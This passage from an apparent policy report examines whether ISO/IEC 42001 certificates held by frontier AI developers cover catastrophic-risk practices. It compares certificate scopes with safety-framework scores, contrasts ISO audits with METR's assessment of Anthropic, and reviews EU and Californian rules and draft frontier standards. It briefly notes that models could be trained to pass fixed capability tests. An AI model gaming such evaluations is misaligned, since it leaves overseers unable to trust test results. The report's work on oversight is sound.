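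But a weak threshold that everyone follows is not a nonconformity, so it would not trigger corrective action under clause 10.2, the most forceful part of the standard. In ordinary quality management, poor limits eventually become apparent. If Marlow tolerates too many faulty helmets, customers return them, the complaints reach the management review and the firm tightens its tests. A threshold for biological weapons may produce no complaints for years and then fail once, causing harm that no correction can undo. Near misses, such as a customer caught trying to plan an attack, could provide earlier warnings, but only if the developer looks for them and treats them as evidence about its threshold.

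Certification could make a weak threshold last longer. A customer or legislator who sees the certificate may assume that someone independent has judged the developer's thresholds, when the auditor has checked only that the developer set and followed them. To rule out Rowan's decision, someone outside the firm would have to set a minimum that the auditor could cite, through a law, a contract or a more specific standard.

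## What frontier developers' certificates cover

CEPA names six large American companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list includes the companies that sell ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which fits the earlier prediction that nearly every frontier developer with business customers would get certified. Whether the certificates cover frontier-risk practices depends on their scopes. The companies describe the scopes on their websites, some by listing services and others in a single sentence.

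| Developer | Certificate announced | Certifier | Stated scope | Is model training inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | November 2024 | Not established | Four AWS services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Unclear |
| Google | December 2024 | Not established | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Unclear, and the scope does not name Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | Schellman | None in the announcement, but Anthropic lists the certificate for its commercial products | Possibly |
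| Microsoft | 2025 | Not established | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | Not for models that other companies trained |
| IBM | 2025 | Schellman | The management system for the Granite language models | Probably |
| OpenAI | By June 2026 | Not established | Consumer and business AI products and models | Probably |
| xAI | None found | | | |
| Meta, Mistral, Cohere, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent | Not checked | | | |

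None of the stated scopes mentions a company's own use of its unreleased models. The six companies in the last row may well hold certificates too.

xAI could also have one that it has not publicised. In its safety framework of 30 June, xAI (2026) refers to ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the standards it evaluates in annual reviews, and xAI (2025) had referred to it six months earlier, but a company can consult a standard without hiring an auditor. Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026), from a public registry, shows only a questionnaire that xAI filled in about its own security. Absence from this registry proves little, however. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates from October of that year, nine months after Anthropic announced its certificate.

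### How Anthropic and OpenAI describe their scopes

When Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, it described a system with policies for designing, developing and deploying AI; testing and monitoring; information for users; and assigned responsibilities. It referred readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. On a support page, Anthropic lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work, and sends users of its consumer plans to a separate page. This separation may only reflect which customers ask about certificates.

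Anthropic also wrote that the certification "builds on" existing work, including its Responsible Scaling Policy. This wording leaves unclear whether the policy is part of the certified system, and so whether Schellman has any reason to examine it. A customer could find out by asking Anthropic for the certification's exact scope and the statement of applicability.

OpenAI states the broadest scope. According to its *Security & privacy* page, its management system covers "consumer and business AI products and models", in its roles as AI producer and AI provider. The page doesn't give the certificate's date or the certifier's name.

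Customers would struggle to work out what this means for a particular product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated on 28 July, shows which audit programmes cover each of eight business products. It has columns for information security, privacy and SOC 2, a common American report on security controls, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* and *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also list security and privacy certificates but not the AI one. These pages may leave it out because they are for customers' security reviewers, who have not yet started asking about it. That is likelier than the certificate being too new to include, because the tracking site stackposture had marked it as verified on 10 June.

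### Hosting a model and training one

In ISO's vocabulary, an AI producer designs and develops AI, and an AI provider supplies it to others. One company can be both and can split its work into several certified management systems. Oracle has one for its cloud AI services and others for its health and life-science businesses.

The difference matters when one company trains a model and another hosts it. Suppose Rowan, the invented developer from the previous section, trains a model in the spring, tests it in the summer and uses it in-house for two months. In the autumn it licenses the model to a cloud company whose hosting service is certified. The cloud company's auditors can check who has access to the stored copy, whether the service keeps logs, what customers learn about the model's limits and how the company vets its suppliers. By then Rowan has decided that a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance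 of mass death is acceptable. The cloud company could refuse to sell the model, but its certificate doesn't cover Rowan's tests, Rowan's decision or the copy of the weights on Rowan's servers.

Microsoft announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its Azure AI Foundry Models service. Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports that the service includes OpenAI's models and that customers can "inherit" governance controls from it. This makes sense for controls that Microsoft operates itself, such as logging. But a bank that uses an OpenAI model through Azure cannot learn from Microsoft's certificate how OpenAI tested the model before supplying it to Microsoft.

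Amazon's certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, Textract and Transcribe. Bedrock sells access to models from several developers, including Amazon itself. Textract extracts text from scanned documents and Transcribe converts speech to text, so they have little to do with catastrophic risk. Amazon could be certified for all four services whether or not its auditors had looked at how it trains its largest models.

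According to Google's compliance page, its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the Gemini app, a consumer product built on a frontier model, so auditors could examine the app's filters and how users report harm. The scope does not mention Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models and wrote Google's frontier safety framework. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) gives bias, fairness, security and privacy as examples of the risks that the certified system manages.

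IBM's certificate comes closest to covering model development, though few people would count IBM as a frontier developer. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist write that the certificate applies to the management system for the Granite models themselves. They describe an audit of governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards, and a system that tracks more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. The certificate therefore probably covers training, but they describe IBM's stress-testing of the models against real-world threats, the work closest to frontier-risk practice, as "beyond certification requirements".

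The wording of OpenAI's certificate could also include training, since it covers models as well as products and lists the role of producer. It does not list the role of user, so an auditor might examine how OpenAI builds and sells a model but not how its researchers use the model before release.

None of these scopes mentions tests for biological weapons, protection of model weights or conditions for halting development. Scopes usually name products rather than practices, so auditors may still have examined these areas. A statement of applicability would give more detail, and companies already share such documents. OpenAI's portal offers one for an ISO standard, probably the one on information security.

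### Certificates and framework scores

If certification improved frontier-risk practices, one might expect certified developers to have better safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%.

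| Developer | Overall score | Governance score | Framework first published | Certificate announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 2023 | January 2025 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2023 | By June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 2024 | December 2024 (Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | February 2025 | 2025 |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | February 2025 | November 2024 |
| Average of these five | 25% | 28% | | |
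| Average of the other seven | 15% | 18% | | |

The other seven are G42, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. The gap of nearly ten points looks meaningful at first, because only 22 of the 792 ways to choose five companies out of 12, or about 3%, give an average at least as high as that of the five certified companies.

That calculation treats the other seven as uncertified, which may be wrong. If Cohere, whose framework scored lowest at 8%, has a certificate, the gap would shrink to 5.5 points. Most of the gap comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon average just under 19%, less than four points above the uncertified group. A company with a large compliance staff and many business customers may also obtain a certificate and write a detailed framework without either affecting the other.

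The separate scores for different parts of the frameworks give a slightly better test of whether certification improved them. ISO/IEC 42001 is most demanding about governance, which includes assigned roles, internal audits and reviews by top management, so if certification had helped, the certified companies should be furthest ahead there. They lead by 10 points on governance but by 18 on risk treatment (31% against 13%), where the standard leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. They lead by about five points each on risk identification and risk analysis. This is weak evidence because there are so few companies, but it doesn't support the idea that certification caused the lead.

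Google is certified, but Google DeepMind's framework had the third-lowest governance score of the 12. Google may have good governance that the framework doesn't describe, since Stelling and colleagues scored only the commitments in each framework. Or the certified system and the framework may belong to different parts of the company, as the certificate's stated scope suggests.

Certification also requires companies to have written criteria for acceptable risk, but all 12 frameworks scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. The certified companies' criteria must therefore be either outside their frameworks, perhaps covering other kinds of risk, or just as vague.

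Even a strong correlation between the two measures would not show that the thresholds are adequate. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could score well for having capability thresholds and still set them too high to catch a dangerous model. ISO auditors would miss this too, so a company with weak thresholds could do well on both measures.

### Which came first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published frameworks before the certificates appeared, so certification cannot have prompted them to start. Amazon published its framework three months after AWS was certified, but it had promised one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. That promise explains the timing better than the AWS audit, which covered four cloud services.

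Six other companies that made the promise, including Mistral, had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues wrote. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. A certificate at any of these companies would be more informative than another at a company with a framework, because it would show that a leading developer can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without even publishing a policy on catastrophic risk.

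Certification could still affect how a framework changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell reasonable updates from retreats because there were no change logs. If a certified company included its framework in its management-system documents, an auditor could ask who approved each change and why.

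xAI shows where this might help. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. A month earlier the company had released a model, Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports a model's test results, although it had committed itself to sharing them. An internal audit that covered the framework should have caught the missing card. It would not have prevented xAI from removing the thresholds, provided that the right person approved the change.

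A researcher could score each company's framework from just before and just after certification. Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed to allow such comparisons. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, issued four months after certification, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. But with perhaps five companies, a single rewritten policy could change the result, and new laws on safety frameworks that took effect in the same period could also have affected the scores.

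### ISO audits and METR's assessment of Anthropic

The audit results that companies have announced are clean. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that the auditors had no findings in November 2025. IBM completed its certification in under three months with no nonconformities, according to Gauthier and Leist. Companies have little reason to publicise a bad audit, so these results don't show how often auditors find problems. A clean result is also weak evidence of how well a company performs. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* for Google's ISO 9001 quality management system disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

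METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, did a very different kind of review. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. The speedup matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to test each one.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | METR's assessment |
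|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the management system meet the standard, and do staff follow it? | How fast are Anthropic's models improving, and how much of the speed-up comes from AI? |
| Time | Roughly 6 to 15 days or more for the initial audit | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff |
| Evidence | Interviews, observation and a sample of records | About 15 interviews, staff surveys, and internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing |
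| Payment | The client pays | No fee, but free use of Anthropic's models for the work |
| What outsiders can read | The certificate and its scope | The conclusions, the main estimates and an account of what Anthropic removed |

The staffing figures, from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), amount to nearly 140 working days. That is at least nine times the length of the initial audit if the audit takes 15 days, though auditing a company as large as Anthropic could take longer.

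METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though different analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. An ISO auditor would have no reason to produce such estimates. The closest thing an auditor would check under ISO/IEC 42001 is whether the company reassessed its risks when it expected a significant change.

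METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows most clearly how the two methods differ. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates its research, and its August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. If the threshold were part of Anthropic's management system, an ISO auditor could check that someone had compared the models with it, recorded the reasoning and obtained approval. METR examined whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

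METR had been blunter in May about an earlier risk report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions (METR, 2026). An ISO auditor with the same doubts would normally put them in a confidential report.

METR's work also has weaknesses. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the removal and to state whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers can judge how much they are taking on trust.

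In both cases, the developer also chose its assessor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and said that evaluators should know how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. The rules for ISO auditors do not specifically require this knowledge of testing. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, but it may still be lenient with a company that could withdraw its access. METR's record at Anthropic is mildly reassuring, because METR published its criticism in May and received deeper access in August.

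Certification has a fixed schedule of yearly audits, whereas Anthropic arranged METR's assessment voluntarily, and that assessment covered one kind of risk at one company. The two could complement each other if Anthropic included its early warning threshold in the scope of its certificate. Schellman could then ask at the next surveillance audit what managers had done about METR's finding that the models might already have crossed that threshold.

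## Laws and new standards that could extend certification to frontier risk

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on acceptable risk. A law or a more specific standard could set one, and so stop a developer like Rowan, our invented example, from accepting a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of a biological attack. The European Union and California already have laws on frontier AI, and standards committees have started work on it. None of these efforts has yet given auditors a limit that would rule out Rowan's decision, though some come closer than ISO/IEC 42001.

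### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not count under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, law enforcement and the running of critical infrastructure. Companies that provide AI for these uses must meet a set of requirements, including ones on data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires them to run a quality management system.

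The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The Commission lists the standards it approves in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that the authorities have to prove that the provider has broken the law.

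ISO/IEC 42001 is not on the list. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard as a European one, and the European Commission considered whether this one would satisfy Article 17. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had ruled the standard unsuitable. It cited "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems.

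ISO defines risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must consider how the software could affect applicants, but it sets its own limit for unfair rejections and can weigh those rejections against its other aims. Under the Act, the company must keep the risk to applicants' fundamental rights acceptable whatever its commercial aims, and a regulator can overrule its judgement.

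The company can still show a regulator its ISO/IEC 42001 records as evidence of good management, but they don't shift the burden of proof.

### The European quality-management standard

In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286:2026, "Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", which was written for Article 17 of the EU AI Act (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission has since recognised the standard, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the legal effect to 14 October. EN 18286 is the only standard so far that gives a presumption of conformity with the Act.

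Three employees of the certification body BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, compared it with ISO/IEC 42001. The main differences are these:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
| What an auditor examines | How the organisation governs its AI | Whether the provider's system keeps each AI product within the law |
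| Source of the criteria | Largely the organisation itself | The AI Act |
| Design and testing | Controls the organisation can select | Requirements for each AI system |
| Serious incidents | A plan for telling users | Reports to the authorities |
| Presumption of conformity | No | Yes, for the duties it covers |

EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition in ISO 9000, which sets out the vocabulary for ISO 9001, refers instead to the requirements of customers and other interested parties. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate already has much of the leadership, planning and internal review that EN 18286 requires. Naderi and colleagues find that the two standards overlap least in their controls on individual products.

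CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001, for customers worldwide, and EN 18286, for European law, and warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost. BSI sells certification and would gain from this, and it overstates the need for auditors in its slides. It tells clients that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU will need a third-party assessment, but the EU AI Act lets providers assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses it lists. Providers also get the presumption of conformity with the Act by following EN 18286, and don't need a certificate for it. Companies may therefore use EN 18286 widely without creating much demand for certification.

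In May 2026 the EU postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

EN 18286 covers frontier risk only incidentally, because a system is classed as high-risk based on its use, not on what the underlying model can do. A hiring tool built on Rowan's model would be covered, but the model's ability to help with biological weapons would not make it high-risk.

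Rowan could adopt the standard voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues estimate that, for providers without high-risk systems, an auditor could fully assess about 47% of the clauses and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16% depend on legal duties that such providers don't have. Because quality in this standard means meeting those duties, the researchers warn that a certificate could come close to "an empty statement" unless the provider declares what it is measuring itself against. Rowan could choose the EU's rules for frontier models for this purpose, but it would not gain a presumption of conformity with them.

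### The EU code of practice

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for these duties, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. Developers can instead use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to demonstrate compliance, but the code gives no presumption of conformity.

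The code goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 on outside assessment. Signatories must normally have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one they have already assessed, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none.

The code's Commitment 8 is closer to a management-system standard. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and describe the arrangement in its safety framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could provide useful evidence for some of this if its scope included the teams that train and test frontier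 models. But the code does not require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or accept one as proof of compliance.

Under the code, Rowan would still write its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to send them to the AI Office. This is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and it has been able to seek fines since August 2026. Unlike an ISO auditor, the office could object to a limit of 1 in 1,000.

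### American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. A company can leave all three outside an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

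A developer must also describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001 or set a minimum amount of outside assessment. A developer could therefore respond to the standards requirement by citing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers only its customer service products. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

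The general wording may matter more once a standard for frontier risk exists, because developers would then have to explain publicly how they used it. If a developer promised in its framework to follow the standard but did not, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers may use the same promises in several jurisdictions. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework in response to the California law and also cited the EU code.

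Colorado's 2024 AI law offered a more direct reward by giving a legal defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and corrected their own violations. It named ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework as such frameworks. But the law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the defence gave nobody a reason to test for catastrophic risks. In 2025 legislators postponed the law to June 2026 so they could revise it, and they may since have removed the defence.

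### Standards for frontier AI

Three projects aim more directly at the most capable models or at ways of testing them. In mid-2026 they stood as follows:

| Project | Stage | Who is drafting it | Expected date | Requirements or guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x, on managing frontier risks | Recruiting participants | An American committee on information technology | None announced | Not announced |
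| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on testing language models | Approved project with a working draft | A joint group of ISO/IEC's AI and software-engineering committees | None announced | Both |
| Safety of AI models, systems and applications | Preliminary | ISO/IEC's AI committee | None announced | Not announced |

ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the American project on 16 June. The project, titled "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI", is to cover the whole process of managing risks such as advanced cyber and biological threats. INCITS, the standards developer in charge, invited companies, government, academics and civil society to take part. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, supports the project.

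Developers can be certified against the finished document only if it contains requirements, because auditors cannot record a nonconformity against guidance. The word "framework" in the title does not show whether it will contain requirements. Some frameworks do, while others, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, are guidance.

The testing standard is further along. Work began on 12 September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. ISO normally allows 18 to 36 months for a project, which would put publication between March 2027 and September 2028. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* describes requirements and guidance for assessing systems that answer text prompts with text. They cover safety and other aspects of quality, and include red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

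This standard could strengthen a management-system certificate, though it would not itself certify a developer's management. A developer could name it under the ISO/IEC 42001 control on testing, and an auditor could then check the tests against detailed rules instead of the developer's own procedure. A test standard could also contain pass marks, since ISO's ban on performance limits applies to management-system standards. ISO's summary of the standard mentions methods, interpretation of results and documentation, but no limits on a model's capabilities.

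The third project is only a preliminary work item, meaning the committee is exploring the subject and its members have not yet voted to write a standard. James Gealy of SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, leads the project, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). He also edits the testing standard.

### What a common standard could achieve

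Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, says the American standard will help risk management keep pace with the technology. Supporters also argue, more practically, that a common standard would set the same minimum for every developer and give auditors requirements to cite. Each developer currently chooses which dangers to cover, which tests to run and which thresholds to set, so a customer cannot easily compare two frameworks, and a company that has never published one can avoid comparison altogether.

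If Rowan had given its volunteers two hours and a basic chat window, they might have solved only 25% of the biological planning tasks instead of 60%, barely more than without the model. Rowan might then have concluded that the model was harmless and released it without filters. A standard could require several days of testing by skilled users with the best available tools, or at least a record of how hard the testers tried. An auditor could then reject the weak test without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

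EN 18286 is some evidence that a management-system standard can set requirements for each product. It comes from the same tradition as ISO/IEC 42001, but its drafters could replace selectable controls with product requirements because the AI Act had already laid down what the products must achieve. A frontier standard has no comparable legal limits to build on, so its drafters would have to agree on limits themselves or leave them to developers.

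### Slow consensus

The Commission requested the European standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. EN 18286 gained legal effect 41 months after the request, when the others were still in development. The unfinished standards include those on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, which are closer to the technical problems of frontier AI.

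Anthropic, by contrast, replaced the May 2025 version of its policy after nine months. At that rate, it would produce four or five versions in the time Europe took to complete one standard.

The last part of the European process was quicker. When the draft of EN 18286 went out for public comment in October 2025, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* gave January 2027 as the planned publication date, and the standard appeared six months before that. But committees have written quality-management standards for almost 40 years, and CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), has annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Nobody has a similar model for a standard on dangerous capabilities.

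The late standards also held up the law, and the EU cited them in the regulation that postponed its high-risk rules. If legislators made frontier developers' duties depend on a standard, slow drafting could postpone those duties too, and a developer that disliked them would have a reason to prolong the drafting. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models avoid this problem because they apply whether or not a standard is ready. The code of practice also took less than a year to write. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others, so they did not need national standards bodies to reach consensus.

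### Industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting of European AI standards. The Commission replied that drafting needs technical experts and that companies are the standards' main users. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

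Outsiders cannot check that figure properly. The Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' employers, and the committee's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who else they work for. An "independent" consultant could have a large AI company as a client. A headcount would also not show differences in time and money. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

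In November 2026, after a 14-month inquiry, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The complaint was therefore stronger on secrecy than on proof that companies had weakened the text.

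The leadership of some projects is also evidence against simple industry control. An organisation for small businesses leads the group that wrote EN 18286, and Gealy, who worked with Ziosi and colleagues to compare developers' frameworks with risk-management standards, is employed by a non-profit. The American project's most prominent supporter, however, represents the companies that the standard would cover. Those companies' engineers know the most about testing frontier models, but the companies would have to pay for any demanding requirement. The drafting group's membership, and whether it publishes the objections it rejects, will be better evidence of influence than the invitation to take part.

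### Immature science

A standard works best when different people can run the same test and get similar results. The Commission reviews European standards against a checklist that includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When it reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of detail in their technical requirements.

Tests for dangerous capabilities would meet those criteria less easily, because the scores depend on how hard the testers try and experts have not agreed on a method. Specifying the tests in a standard would make results easier to compare, but developers could train their models to do well on them, and the tests might soon become too easy to reveal differences between models. A company could then pass an audit using a test that experts no longer trust.

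This is a good reason not to write today's tests and thresholds into a document that takes years to change, but it is a weaker objection to rules on how to conduct and report tests. A standard could require developers to disclose how many hours their testers spent, which tools they used and how confident they are in the result, even while researchers disagree about which tasks best predict a biological attack. ISO has also chosen to publish its testing project as a technical specification, which is a suitable format because it needs less agreement than a full international standard and ISO reviews it after three years instead of five.

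The project's scope may be a bigger problem than its format. It covers systems that turn text prompts into text answers, while some of the most serious cyber risks come from AI agents that operate computers. A developer could follow the finished standard without testing whether its model can break into a network on its own.
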